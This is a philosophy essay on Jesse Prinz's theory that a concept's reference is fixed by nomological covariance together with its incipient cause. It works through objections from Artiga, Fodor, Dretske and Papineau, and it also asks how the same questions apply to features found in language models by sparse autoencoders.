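# Prinz's incipient-cause condition and the first causes of features in language models

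## What is the problem of saying what a concept refers to?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* starts from the ordinary understanding that concepts are the constituents of thoughts. Someone who thinks that dogs bark uses a concept of dogs and a concept of barking, and can use the same concept of dogs to think that dogs need walking. Philosophers often write the names of concepts in capitals to distinguish a concept such as DOG, which is in a person's mind, from the animals it refers to.

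DOG is also about dogs, and philosophers call this relation reference. In *Reference*, Devitt (1998) notes that some philosophers in effect reserve the word for names, as when "Socrates" refers to Socrates, while others also use it for the relation between "philosopher" and all philosophers. The broad usage is more useful for concepts, since so many of them are concepts of kinds. Reference matters because truth depends on it. The thought that the animal by the bins is a dog is true only if the animal is something DOG refers to. If DOG referred to both dogs and foxes, the thought would be true even if the animal were a fox.

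It is usually easy to say what a concept refers to, but harder to explain what makes it refer to that thing. Devitt treats the second question as the central one. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the question is what makes my thought about horses a thought about horses and not, say, sheep. The philosopher Jesse Prinz's answer gives a special role to a concept's first cause, meaning whatever led to the concept's existence. His is one of several causal answers, and the reasons for wanting a causal answer are older than his theory.

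### Why look to causes?

For much of the twentieth century, the most popular account of reference was that words refer by means of descriptions. It grew out of the work of Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. On this account, a speaker associates "Aristotle" with a description such as "the last great philosopher of antiquity", and the name refers to whoever fits it. Likewise, "tiger" refers to whatever fits a description that mentions stripes and eating meat.

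Around 1970 Saul Kripke and Keith Donnellan argued that speakers often know too little, or have the facts too wrong, for the descriptions they associate with a word to determine what it refers to. Devitt observes that some people associate "Einstein" with "the inventor of the atomic bomb", yet they still refer to Einstein. Many people who use "elm" and "beech" could not say how the trees differ. Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, where the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different compound, XYZ. Oscar on Earth and his cell-for-cell duplicate on Twin Earth associate the same descriptions with "water", but Oscar refers to H2O and his twin to XYZ. If Putnam is right, what is inside a speaker's head is not enough to determine what their words refer to.

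Descriptions could not fully explain reference even if speakers always got them right. If "tiger" refers to tigers because tigers are carnivorous and striped, we still have to explain how "carnivorous" and "striped" refer. Further descriptions would raise the same question about their own words, so some words or concepts must connect with the world by other means.

Naturalists about the mind also want an explanation of reference that does not rely on reference, meaning or any related notion. Artiga (2014), in *Prinz's Naturalistic Theory of Intentional Content*, describes the project as using notions such as causation, information and covariance to explain why certain states refer to certain entities. Paul Grice's 1948 account of meaning does not meet this requirement. Grice explained what a speaker means by an utterance in terms of the effect the speaker intends it to have on an audience,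 which may well be correct but takes the content of the intention for granted.

Causation is an attractive candidate because the sciences already use it and because it seems to give the right answer in simpler cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* takes one such case from Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper started much of the recent discussion. Judy and Trudy are identical twins, and somebody has a photograph of Judy. It seems to be a photograph of Judy because she stood in front of the camera and so helped produce it. Likeness cannot be the reason, since the photograph looks just as much like Trudy.

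### The simple causal view, and a lizard

The most direct way to turn this into a theory is to say that a concept refers to whatever causes it to become active. A *tokening* is one occurrence of a concept becoming active, as DOG does when a dog runs past. On the simple causal view, a concept C refers to Xs if and only if Xs cause tokenings of C.

In Artiga's example, snakes cause tokenings of the concept SNAKE, but so do lizards and, at dusk, wooden sticks. Suppose a walker sees a lizard in the grass, SNAKE becomes active, and she thinks "there's a snake". She is plainly mistaken, which requires that SNAKE refer to snakes but not to lizards. On the simple view, however, SNAKE also refers to lizards because a lizard caused a tokening of it, so her thought was true. By the same reasoning, SNAKE refers to sticks and to anything else that could mislead her in this way.

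The simple view has a worse problem than its odd verdict about reptiles. It gives thoughts the sort of meaning that smoke has. Smoke in an unspoiled forest means fire, in the sense that where there is smoke there has been fire, and meaning of this sort cannot be false. The view therefore cannot explain how thoughts can be false, which is the feature of thought that most needed explaining.

Artiga distinguishes two failures, leaving no room for error and giving a concept a mixed set of referents. A theory could fix one without fixing the other. For example, if a rule excluded sticks but included lizards, the walker would be wrong about the stick, but SNAKE would still refer to both snakes and lizards.

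### Three problems for any causal theory

The *disjunction problem* is the general form of the lizard case. If a concept refers to whatever would cause it, then it refers to "snake or lizard or stick" and can never be misapplied. Jerry Fodor gave the problem its best-known statement in 1984. Many unwanted causes could set off the concept DOG, including a fox in bad light, a dose of LSD or a well-placed microelectrode. Counting only the causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light and a sober observer, excludes some of these causes, but it does not explain why DOG refers to dogs rather than to dogs seen in good light, or why it still refers to dogs after sunset.

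The *chain problem* arises even when nobody has made a mistake. A dog reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, the retina sends signals to the brain, and DOG becomes active. Every link in this chain causes the tokening, so something must determine that DOG refers to the dog and not to the retinal image. Appealing to normal conditions doesn't solve the problem, because the retinal image is also a cause of the tokening in perfect daylight. Philosophers of perception also discuss this as the problem of distal content. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* illustrates it with a snake and a snake-shaped impression on the retina, and criticizes a recent attempt to solve it.

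One object belongs to many kinds, so something must determine which of them a concept refers to. This is the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as". Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, gives the example of the word "horse". Someone might introduce the word by pointing at a single horse, but that animal is also a mammal, a vertebrate and perhaps a pet, so the pointing alone doesn't explain why the word covers all horses and only horses. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, who did much to develop the causal theory of names, suggested that the person introducing the word must already think of the object under some general category such as "animal". Jutronić points out that the theory then relies on an unexplained thought about animals, though it was meant to explain how thoughts are about anything. Devitt later wondered whether the problem was more a matter for psychology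 than for philosophy.

No solution to these problems is generally accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a recurring worry that each way of picking out the right causes may presuppose the notion of meaning it was supposed to explain.

Two kinds of theory matter most for Prinz. In etiological theories, the things that actually gave rise to a concept, or to the word for it, determine what the concept refers to. In informational theories, reference depends on what would reliably activate the concept, regardless of what first caused it.

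Twin Earth shows that a concept's history can differ from what reliably triggers it. Only H2O is part of the history of Oscar's concept WATER, but XYZ would trigger the concept just as reliably. Some theories don't fit neatly into either the historical or the informational group. Fred Dretske's informational theory includes some history because it appeals to a period of learning, while Fodor's proposal, asymmetric dependence, appeals to relations among the causal laws themselves. Other theories rely on biological function. Prinz requires both a history and a reliable connection.

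### What is inside a language model?

Causal theorists wrote mostly about animals with eyes and ears, but their project isn't limited to brains. If a purely physical system can have content of its own, then a robot or computer that really thinks would have internal components with content, and physical conditions alone would give them that content. Whether present language models think is a separate question, but they do have internal states that respond selectively to particular topics, such as dogs or snakes. We can ask what such a state is about and what made it about that.

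A language model is a program that reads and predicts text in units called *text tokens*, each of which is a word or a fragment of a word. A common word like "dog" is often a single text token, while a rarer one like "dachshund" may take several. Each text token is an entry in a fixed list, commonly of tens of thousands of entries or more, and the entry for "dog" does not resemble a dog in any way.

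The word "token" therefore has two senses. Philosophers use it for a particular occurrence of a representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition of reference, for example, counts names, mental states and pictures as "representational tokens". Engineers use it for a piece of text. From here on, *tokening* means one occurrence of a concept or feature becoming active, and *text token* means the unit of text. They need different names because a text token, which a model takes in, can cause a tokening, which is an event inside the model.

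The model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, a large set of numbers (billions of them, in large models) that determine how it turns the text so far into a prediction. The weights typically start out random. Training then goes through an enormous amount of text, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every text token that might come next. The training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text token that actually comes next. If the text reads "she took the dog for a walk" and the model gave "walk" a probability of 0.25, the penalty is about 1.39 in natural logarithms; at 0.5 it is about 0.69. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. Nobody tells the model what a dog is, and no step checks its predictions against an actual dog.

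Engineers save copies of a model's weights, called *checkpoints*, during training. A researcher can run an early checkpoint on the same sentences as the finished model and see what has changed. This gives researchers studying first causes in models an advantage over developmental psychologists, who have no saved copy of a child's mind from before the child acquired the concept DOG.

When a language model processes a text token, each layer produces a long list of numbers. This list is the model's internal activity at that layer, and it can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A *feature* is a direction in that space that responds to a recognisable pattern in the input. For example, researchers speak of a dog feature if the activity lies far along a certain direction whenever the text concerns dogs, and hardly at all otherwise. Models seem to have more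 features than dimensions, so features seldom line up with single numbers in the list, and each number tends to contribute to many unrelated features.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool for pulling these patterns apart. It is a small network that researchers train, separately from the language model, to rebuild the model's activity out of a large stock of directions while using only a few at a time. In symbols, it approximates the activity h as

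h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each f is the strength with which that direction is active on the text token in question. In the standard version, training penalises errors in the reconstruction and also penalises the sum of the strengths, so that most of them come out at zero. A variant called a crosscoder works on several checkpoints at once, which makes it possible to follow a feature over the course of training.

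The tool outputs directions and strengths, but no labels. To label a feature, a researcher typically collects the passages on which it is most active and looks for what they have in common. This method is sensible, but as a theory of what the feature is about, it is the simple causal view again. Suppose a feature labeled "dog" also becomes active on a passage about wolves. The feature may have misfired, or it may always have been a feature for canines, and a researcher can't tell which from a list of the passages that activate it.

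The chain problem is also different for language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes, among the awkward cases for causal theories, a person who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of dogs with no dog in the room. This is a side case for people, since most of them have also seen dogs. Many current models train on images as well as text, but in a model trained on text alone, every tokening of a dog feature is like the Fido case. Words trigger the feature, and its more distant causes are the people who wrote them and the dogs that some of those people had seen. This raises the question of what caused the feature when it first formed.

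## How do Prinz's two conditions fix what a concept refers to?

*Furnishing the Mind* (2002), where Prinz set out his theory, defends the old empiricist claim that human concepts consist of stored perceptions and combinations of them. On this view DOG is something like a bundle of memories of how dogs look, sound and smell. The bundle helps to explain how people recognise dogs and reason about them, but what DOG refers to depends on the concept's causal connections with things outside the head. If DOG referred instead to whatever matched the bundle, this would be the description theory again, with stored perceptions in place of words.

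On page 251 Prinz sums up these connections in two clauses. X is the intentional content of a concept C if

1. Xs nomologically covary with tokenings of C, and
2. an X was the incipient cause of C.

"Intentional content" is Prinz's term for what the concept refers to. "Nomologically" means as a matter of natural law, so the covariance condition covers what Xs would do, not only what they have done so far. The incipient cause is whatever actually caused the concept to form. If a dog led someone to form the concept DOG, and dogs would reliably activate it, then DOG refers to dogs.

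The summary uses "if" rather than "if and only if". Read strictly, it makes the two conditions jointly sufficient but leaves open whether a concept could refer to something without meeting both. Artiga quoted it with "if" in *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content* (2012) but changed this to "if and only if" in the 2014 article, adding that Prinz has the great majority of concepts in mind and allows that some get their content in another way. The stronger reading is better because Prinz calls both conditions necessary elsewhere in the chapter. The choice between readings matters for concepts that meet only one condition, such as those of Swampman, an imaginary duplicate of a person that lightning produces by accident and that therefore has no history of meeting dogs.

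### What would activate the concept?

Prinz (p. 241) says that Xs nomologically covary with a concept C when, other things being equal, Xs activate C in every nearby possible world where the thinker has C. A possible world is a complete way things might have been, and a nearby one differs only a little from how things are. Artiga checks whether trees covary with someone's concept TREE by considering worlds where trees are slightly taller or a different colour, or where human eyesight works slightly differently. Trees would still activate TREE in those worlds, so they covary with it.

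Prinz needs the qualification "other things being equal" because a tree on the far side of a wall activates nothing. But someone has to say which things must be equal, and if the answer is "whatever lets people recognise trees correctly", the definition relies on the notion of correctness it was supposed to explain. Artiga leaves the qualification out of the 2014 statement of the theory for roughly this reason.

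Covariance of this sort doesn't depend on how often something has activated the concept, so it isn't a correlation. A person who has met only one okapi can have a concept that covaries with okapis. Covariance also doesn't depend on what else activates the concept, so dogs covary with DOG even if foxes sometimes activate it. Prinz's definition therefore differs both from theories based on actual correlations between concepts and their causes and from Fodor's theory, which compares a concept's different causes with one another. We apply Prinz's test to each candidate separately, and several candidates can pass.

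Prinz uses covariance to deal with the chain problem and the qua problem. His example for the chain problem is wildebeests. Suppose a tourist sees a wildebeest and WILDEBEEST becomes active. In the actual world, the animal and its image on her retina both cause the tokening. But wildebeests could have looked somewhat different, with paler coats or straighter horns. In a world where they do, they still activate WILDEBEEST, but through a different retinal image. So wildebeests cause tokenings in all the nearby worlds, while the image from the actual world causes them in only some.

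Hearing works the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when someone hears a dog, the concept DOG might be about the dog, the sound it makes, the vibration of the eardrum or the movement of a small bone in the inner ear. If dogs had barked differently, the sound and the movements in the ear would have differed, but dogs would still have been the source.

This argument assumes that in a world where wildebeests have always been paler, the tourist would have learned to recognise them by their paler look. If she had the visual template she has now, the pale wildebeests might not activate it while the old image still would, which is the opposite of what Prinz needs. His account of nominal content, described below, is meant to justify the assumption. A critic could also object that some retinal image or other occurs in every one of these worlds, and Artiga thinks that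 covariance as Prinz defines it does not solve the chain problem.

Prinz's example for the qua problem is MONARCH, the concept of a large orange and black butterfly. Any monarch is also a butterfly, an insect and an animal. But a cabbage white doesn't activate MONARCH even in full view and good light, so butterflies in general, unlike monarchs, fail the test.

For this to work, "Xs" has to mean Xs in general. Artiga reads the definition more loosely, so that butterflies also meet it, because any monarch that activates the concept is also a butterfly. Prinz can't have meant it that way, since he lists butterflies among the things that covariance excludes. But the general reading excludes only categories that are too broad, not ones that are too narrow. Female monarchs in general activate MONARCH, and the butterfly that led someone to form the concept may well have been female, yet the concept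 also covers males.

An earlier version of the theory had a way to close this gap. Prinz (2000), in *The duality of content*, required that Xs cause tokenings in all nearby worlds with our laws of nature, and that they do so in virtue of being Xs. He then spelled out "in virtue of". When a particular thing that is an X causes a tokening, it does so in virtue of being an X if either of the following holds:

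- it would not have caused the tokening if it had not been an X, or
- nothing else was sufficient, by the laws of nature, to cause the tokening.

We can apply this test to a female monarch. She would still have activated MONARCH if she had been male, and being a monarch was enough to activate it whatever her sex. Neither alternative holds, so the concept does not covary with female monarchs as such.

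The 2002 definition drops the "in virtue of" requirement and adds "other things being equal". Artiga doesn't recommend restoring the requirement, because if we could simply say that monarchs activate MONARCH because they are monarchs, we wouldn't need nearby worlds or first causes, and "in virtue of" would do little more than name the relation we wanted to explain. This objection seems right about the phrase on its own. Prinz's explanation of the phrase has content, as the female monarch example shows, but it is hard to apply to monarchs themselves. If a monarch had not been a monarch, it might have been some other orange and black butterfly, and might have activated the concept anyway.

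The viceroy is a separate species of butterfly that resembles the monarch so closely that most people can't tell them apart. Viceroys would activate an ordinary person's MONARCH in all the nearby worlds, so they covary with it just as monarchs do. If covariance alone fixed reference, MONARCH would refer to both monarchs and viceroys, and nobody who took a viceroy for a monarch would be making a mistake. This is the disjunction problem again, and Prinz uses the concept's history to solve it.

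### What actually formed the concept?

Suppose seeing a monarch leads a girl to form a concept of that sort of butterfly, and no viceroy plays a part. Years later she sees a viceroy, and it activates the concept. Her thought that it is the same sort of butterfly is false, even if she could not have told the two apart and nobody ever corrects her.

Her concept's history would not have been enough by itself. The insect on the milkweed was a monarch, but it was also a butterfly and an animal, so a butterfly and an animal led her to form the concept too. In terms of sets, let V contain the kinds that would activate her concept, and let H contain the kinds to which its incipient cause belonged:

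V = {monarchs, viceroys}

H = {monarchs, butterflies, insects, animals}

Monarchs are the only kind in both sets, so the concept refers to monarchs. For this to work, the sets must contain only genuine kinds. Otherwise "monarch or viceroy" would belong in both, since everything in that class would activate the concept and the original butterfly was a member. Artiga makes a similar point about "H2O or XYZ", and Prinz needs some reason to exclude such artificial classes.

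Artiga describes the incipient cause both as the first cause of a concept and as the thing that originated its creation, but these can differ. A child may have to see several monarch butterflies before she has a concept of them, in which case no single butterfly formed it. Prinz's condition concerns the formation of the concept, so every monarch that contributed to it should count as an incipient cause, not just the first one she saw.

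Prinz also discusses BUSH PIG, a concept of an African wild pig, and three illicit causes that might activate it: pregnant warthogs, twin bush pigs on another planet, and wild boars. Suppose a traveller formed the concept when she saw a bush pig. She can normally tell warthogs from bush pigs, but a pregnant warthog's bulk confuses her. The twin bush pigs look exactly like the ones on Earth but are a different kind of animal, and she will never meet one. Wild boars live on Earth, and suppose she has never learned to tell them from bush pigs.

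None of these animals had any part in forming her concept, so it doesn't refer to any of them. This holds for an animal she would confuse with bush pigs only in odd circumstances, one she would confuse with them every time, and one she could meet only by space travel. The same result is harder to get from Dretske's and Fodor's theories, although Prinz has described his own theory as a combination of the two.

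### Why not use Dretske's theory or Fodor's?

Dretske started from a strict notion of information. A signal carries the information that a bush pig is present only if, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, the probability that a bush pig is present is 1:

P(bush pig | signal) = 1

Information in this sense can't be false, so a mistaken thought needs another explanation. Dretske (1983), in *Knowledge and the flow of information*, which summarises his 1981 book of the same name, explains such mistakes through learning. As a person learns, a structure in the brain acquires the role of carrying a certain kind of information, and that role gives the structure its content, whether a later belief that uses it is true or false. For example, a pupil might see bush pigs at close range, with a teacher to correct her, until some structure in her brain becomes active only when a bush pig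 is there. If a warthog later activates the same structure, she falsely thinks she is looking at a bush pig, because the structure's content was settled during the lessons.

Fodor objected that there is no principled moment at which learning stops and mistakes become possible. He also asked about animals missing from the lessons. Perhaps no wild boar came near the pupil while she was learning. If one had, it would have activated the same structure, so the structure seems to have indicated "bush pig or wild boar" all along. The pupil was merely lucky not to see one, whereas Dretske's probability of 1 is supposed to hold as a matter of law.

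Prinz avoids this objection by asking what actually caused the concept, not what would have caused it. A wild boar would have activated the structure during the lessons, and might even have led the pupil to form the same concept, but none did. Wild boars pass the covariance test because of what would have happened, but that doesn't affect which animals actually led her to form the concept. Prinz is closer to Kripke than to Dretske here. On Kripke's account of names, "Aristotle" refers to the baby who received the name, even though the parents would have given it to another baby if the midwife had handed them the wrong one.

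Prinz's condition also reduces the boundary problem, because it concerns only the period in which the concept formed, not a whole course of instruction. Some of the problem remains, since a concept that takes weeks to form may have no exact moment when it is finished.

Fodor's own theory, asymmetric dependence, makes no use of history. He published it in 1987 and refined it in 1990, and its main idea is that mistakes depend on correct uses in a way that correct uses don't depend on mistakes. For BUSH PIG, the theory comes to this:

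- Bush pigs cause tokenings of BUSH PIG, as a matter of law.
- If bush pigs did not cause them, pregnant warthogs would not cause them either.
- If pregnant warthogs did not cause them, bush pigs still would.

This is quite convincing in the warthog case. The traveller mistakes the pregnant warthog for a bush pig only because she has a way of recognising bush pigs, and if a zoologist corrected her, bush pigs would still activate the concept.

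Wild boars and twin bush pigs are harder cases for Fodor's theory. If the traveller can't tell them from bush pigs, the same snout and bristles activate BUSH PIG in every case. Unless she became better at telling pigs apart, any change that stopped boars from activating the concept would also stop bush pigs from activating it. The dependence would then run in both directions, and Fodor's theory would give no reason to say that the concept refers to bush pigs alone.

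Fodor answered the parallel problem about water by suggesting that speakers intend to use the word "water" only for the same stuff as their local samples, so they would stop applying it to XYZ if they could tell XYZ from H2O. That is plausible about speakers, but it relies on an intention, as Grice's account of meaning does. It also relies on the samples that speakers have actually come across, which are part of their history. Prinz's condition uses the samples directly, without the intention.

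Artiga finds the appeal to first causes poorly motivated and asks why a concept's beginning should matter so much more than its later history. The twin bush pigs give at least part of a reason. They look exactly like bush pigs and would activate the concept in the same way, so the obvious place to look for a difference is in the traveller's encounters with the two kinds of animal. But this doesn't show that the first encounter should decide what the concept refers to, and Prinz's case for that is weaker.

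### Kinds, appearances and individuals

The two conditions still leave an awkward candidate. The insect on the milkweed was a monarch, but it was also a monarch-looking thing, and monarch-looking things would activate MONARCH. Something must explain why the concept refers to a species and not to a look. We can't just exclude looks, because some concepts do refer to them, as the concept of a golden colour does. Others refer to individuals. Prinz calls this the semantic-marker problem, and on pages 242 and 243 he gives a test for each sort of concept:

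- C is a concept of a kind if Xs would still activate it had they looked different.
- C is a concept of an appearance if Xs would not activate it had they always looked different.
- C is a concept of an individual if, out of several objects that look exactly like X, at most one would activate it.

The metal gold shows how the tests for kinds and appearances differ. If gold had always been grey, people could still have mined it, weighed it and had a concept of it. Grey lumps of it would have activated that concept, but not the concept of a golden colour. So GOLD is a concept of a kind, and the colour concept is one of an appearance.

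The identical twins Judy and Trudy illustrate the test for individuals. A friend of Judy's who meets both twins at a party will apply her concept of Judy to at most one of them, though she may pick the wrong one. If she sees two identical monarchs, she will apply MONARCH to both. The test has to involve objects that she can compare, because Trudy alone would probably activate the concept of Judy as well as Judy does.

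Prinz presents these tests as further detail about covariance, but they require more than the original definition does. Covariance concerns nearby worlds, and as Artiga points out, a world in which things look different may be a distant one. A world where gold is grey is presumably further away than a world where trees are a little taller. The tests separate the species from its look, but not monarchs from butterflies, since both are kinds. Prinz still depends on the covariance condition for that.

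### Real and nominal content

In the wildebeest and gold examples, someone recognises the same thing by a different look in a different world. Section 10.3 of *Furnishing the Mind* explains how this is possible by giving each concept two contents. A concept's *real content* is the kind or individual it refers to, which the two conditions determine. Its *nominal content* is the set of appearances by which it detects that kind or individual. For WATER, the real content is H2O, and the nominal content is roughly a clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain and fills rivers. Prinz adapts the terms from John Locke, who distinguished a substance's real essence, the hidden constitution that makes it what it is, from its nominal essence, the observable properties by which people sort things under a name.

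Prinz treats nominal content as a second kind of reference rather than a description in the thinker's head, because clearness and wetness are properties of things in the world, just as being H2O is. But only the real content determines whether a thought is true or false. If Oscar travels to Twin Earth, points at a glass of XYZ and thinks that it contains water, he is wrong, even though the liquid has all the appearances by which he detects water.

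By distinguishing real content from nominal content, Prinz can explain some facts that reference alone can't. Oscar and his twin think about different liquids, yet both reach for a glass when they are thirsty because their concepts share the same nominal content. Two concepts can also have the same real content but different nominal contents. The concepts of the evening star and the morning star both have the planet Venus as their real content, but people detect Venus by different appearances in each case, so someone can have both concepts for years before learning that they refer to the same thing.

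In *Philosophical Studies* in 2013, Prinz illustrated the relation between the two contents with a tiger. On the picture he describes, a person who looks at a tiger visually experiences only its stripes and outline. Because she has learned to use these to detect tigers and draw conclusions about them, her experience comes to represent the property of being a tiger. No one can see a tiger's essence, but people can represent it by means of the tiger's appearance.

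Prinz (2006), in *Beyond appearances*, took the same idea much further and argued that people can perceive abstract things such as uncles and instances of injustice, which have no characteristic look. A boy might detect one uncle by his cough and another because the boy's mother is scolding the man as only a sister would. If such different signs can all lead to a representation of uncles, then what a concept refers to does not depend much on the particular signs that activate it.

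Prinz needs this independence to handle the pale wildebeests. The representation that detects a kind may vary across the worlds that fix a concept's real content. To find the real content of WILDEBEEST, we keep the concept the same, let the means of detection change with the animals' looks, and ask what activates the concept throughout, which is wildebeests. To find its nominal content, we keep the means of detection the same and ask what it responds to, which is a certain shape and colouring on any animal. The tourist's present visual template might well fail to respond to pale wildebeests, but this concerns her concept's nominal content and doesn't stop the concept from covarying with wildebeests.

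Prinz's answer to the chain problem is therefore something of a compromise. He agrees that WILDEBEEST is in one sense about a look, which is closer to the thinker than the animal's species is. He denies only that the look determines whether her thoughts are true.

The compromise depends on whether we can identify the same concept in different worlds. If the template can change, something else must make WILDEBEEST the same concept in a world of pale wildebeests as it is in ours. We can't say the concepts are the same because both refer to wildebeests, since the comparison between worlds was supposed to settle what the concept refers to. Most theorists could distinguish a concept from the perceptions that activate it, but for Prinz the concept is made of perceptual representations, and those representations change between the worlds. He might instead appeal to the concept's origin and say that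 if the wildebeest the tourist first saw had been paler, the same encounter would have given her the same concept with a different template. The first cause would then help determine both which concept she has and what it refers to.

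## Does the theory survive its main objections?

If a concept's first cause matters this much, Prinz has to say when a concept begins. But people learn about dogs gradually. A toddler may call every furry animal a dog, and years later she is still finding out how dogs age and which breeds herd sheep. Fodor objected that Dretske had no principled way to say when learning stops, and Prinz seems open to a similar objection about when a concept starts.

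On page 252 of *Furnishing the Mind*, Prinz answers by separating the acquisition of a concept from later learning. A child acquires DOG when encounters with dogs first lead her to form a representation she can store and reuse. What she learns later may improve that representation, but it comes too late to be an incipient cause. So Prinz can accept that learning never ends, as long as it has a beginning that dogs were responsible for, even if that beginning is somewhat blurred.

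Cain (2012), in *The Proxytype Theory of Concepts*, raises a problem that tests this distinction. Prinz holds that long-term memory contains a network of linked perceptual representations for each familiar category. When someone thinks about dogs, a small part of the dog network becomes active in working memory and stands in for dogs in general. Prinz calls these parts *proxytypes* and, strictly speaking, identifies concepts with them. The network keeps growing. Someone who meets a Pomeranian for the first time may add a representation of its fluffy coat and small face. Cain thinks it highly likely that non-dogs have also contributed to the network, perhaps a fox that someone mistook for a dog. If so, the network formed through encounters with a category wider than dogs, and the concepts drawn from it should refer to that category.

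On Prinz's condition, only the animals that led to a network's formation count towards what it refers to, so a fox that adds an image to a dog network ten years later does not change the network's reference. But that image is itself a possible proxytype, and a fox caused it. If we apply Prinz's two conditions to the image alone, it refers to foxes, even when its owner uses it to think about dogs. Prinz therefore has to defend the further claim that the parts of a network take their content from the whole.

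### Why should the beginning matter?

Even if concepts have clear beginnings, Artiga sees no reason why a concept's beginning should have a special role in fixing its reference. Papineau offers a reason in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*. In his example, you look closely at a bird in your garden, later picture it and wonder whether it was a migrant, and recognise it when it comes back. Papineau thinks you have stored a sensory template, which becomes active when you see the bird again or imagine it. The function of such a template is to collect information about something and make it available at the next encounter.

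The first cause matters on this account because it is normally the source of the information. If you notice that a bird has a pleasant song, this will help you later only if you are dealing with the same bird or the same sort of bird. A perceptual concept therefore normally refers to whatever led you to form it, even if you are bad at recognising that thing and often apply the concept to something else.

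But Papineau's reason supports a weaker rule than Prinz's. Papineau says that if something other than the original source comes to trigger the template regularly, and information from it eclipses the old information, the concept should count as referring to the new source. He regards this as a special case that leaves the general rule intact. Prinz can't add the exception so easily, because he treats the first cause as a necessary condition of reference.

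### Sally's alligators

Prinz discusses a case of this sort on pages 252 to 254. Sally forms a concept when she sees alligators. After that she meets only crocodiles, and she applies the same concept to them. If she can't tell the two apart, both would activate her concept. But only alligators caused it to form, so it refers to alligators, and she is wrong each time she applies it to a crocodile.

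Artiga finds this extremely counterintuitive. He imagines that the person in Sally's position becomes a crocodile expert, who knows a great deal about the animals and identifies them quickly. He also suggests that his own concept BUTTERFLY might have come from a butterfly puppet. Even if it did, he has applied it to butterflies ever since, so he would surely be thinking about insects by now, not puppets.

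Prinz has two replies. One is to accept the result and compare concepts with tools. A tool made for swatting flies remains a fly swatter even if its owner only ever uses it as a paperweight. In the same way, a concept that alligators produced remains a concept of alligators, whatever Sally does with it. His other reply is that Sally may have acquired a new concept. Prinz holds that when what a concept covaries with changes, the concept undergoes a *transformation*, in which a new concept with its own incipient causes replaces the old one. If this has happened to Sally's concept, crocodiles caused the new one and she is right about them after all.

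The comparison with tools is the weaker reply. Artiga points out that a fly swatter is for swatting flies because somebody intended it to be, which is why a swatter that has never hit a fly is still a swatter. Prinz can't say the same about concepts, because he would then be explaining what thoughts are about by appealing to intentions, which are themselves about things. Artiga adds that a tool can have several functions at once. We don't mind calling the object on the desk a fly swatter because we can also call it a paperweight, but Prinz doesn't allow Sally's concept to be about both alligators and crocodiles.

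A bodily organ would have been a better comparison, since hearts have a function that nobody intended. But the functions of organs can change. Feathers probably kept animals warm before any animal flew with them, and it would be odd to insist that a swift's wing feathers are really for warmth. This comparison supports Papineau's view that origins matter until something else replaces them.

Artiga objects that transformation has to happen at a precise moment. If Sally's new concept arises when she has seen 56 crocodiles, then she was wrong about the 55th, which she thought of as an alligator, and right about the 56th, though nothing important happened in between. Artiga had put this as a dilemma in 2012. If the first crocodile produces a new concept, then nobody ever misapplies a concept, because every apparent mistake creates a new one. If it doesn't, some later crocodile must, and the choice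 of which is arbitrary. He thinks it more natural to say that the concept's meaning changes gradually, and that Prinz can't say this because his theory ties meaning to a first cause.

Prinz can answer most of this, because his rule concerns what would activate the concept, not how many crocodiles Sally has seen. Crocodiles have narrower snouts than alligators, and a lower tooth that shows when the mouth is shut. If her stored representation slowly comes to fit these features, until an alligator in full view would no longer activate it, then alligators fail the covariance condition and the old concept loses its referent. Seeing one crocodile does not change the representation this much, so she can still mistake a crocodile for an alligator. The change may take months, and for some of that time there may be no fact about which concept she has. That does not mean she never has a definite concept,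 just as some men are bald even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald.

Prinz needs to state the rule more carefully. If any change in covariance produced a new concept, a girl who learned to tell viceroys from monarchs would lose her old concept of monarchs and could no longer use it to admit that she had been wrong about the viceroy. A better rule would be that a new concept arises only when the old concept's referent stops activating it. This narrower rule still covers Artiga's expert, since someone who can identify crocodiles reliably presumably doesn't mistake alligators for crocodiles.

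Appealing to transformation doesn't work if Sally never learns the difference between alligators and crocodiles. Alligators would still activate her concept, although she hasn't seen one in forty years and everything she knows about nests and hunting comes from crocodiles. Prinz has to say that she has many false beliefs about alligators, whereas Papineau can say, more naturally, that she has true beliefs about crocodiles.

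Gareth Evans had made a similar point against Kripke in 1973. "Madagascar" was a name for part of the African mainland until Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied it to the island. The name now refers to the island, although nobody decided to change it. Kripke's theory is most convincing for names, so if a name's origin can stop determining what it refers to, it is hard to see why a concept's origin should determine its reference forever.

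### Two kinds of tree

Artiga also objects that Prinz's theory makes what a concept refers to depend too much on luck. Suppose someone has a single concept that she applies equally to trees of kind A and trees of kind B. She has never heard anyone speak of either kind, and she doesn't intend to defer to experts about what her concept refers to. On Artiga's reading of the theory, it refers only to the kind she saw first. He argues that after she has used it for both kinds for years, it should refer to both, regardless of which she saw first.

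The appeal to luck has little force by itself. Oscar's concept WATER refers to H2O because he had the luck to be born on Earth, and few people who accept Putnam's story are troubled by that. The woman's years of applying her concept equally to A trees and B trees are harder to dismiss. Prinz can accommodate them in one version of the case. If she saw several trees of each kind before she had the concept, then both kinds helped to form it. Both would also activate it, so it refers to both. Prinz doesn't need an artificial kind called "A or B" as the cause.

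If a single A tree was enough to form the concept, however, she is wrong about every B tree for the rest of her life. Artiga uses another case with the same structure against the covariance condition. A boy called John loses part of his sight in a road accident and can no longer tell oranges from tangerines. He applies one concept to both, and its first cause happened to be an orange. In nearby worlds he escapes the accident and applies the concept only to oranges. Artiga concludes that Prinz must take the concept to refer only to oranges, when intuitively it refers to both.

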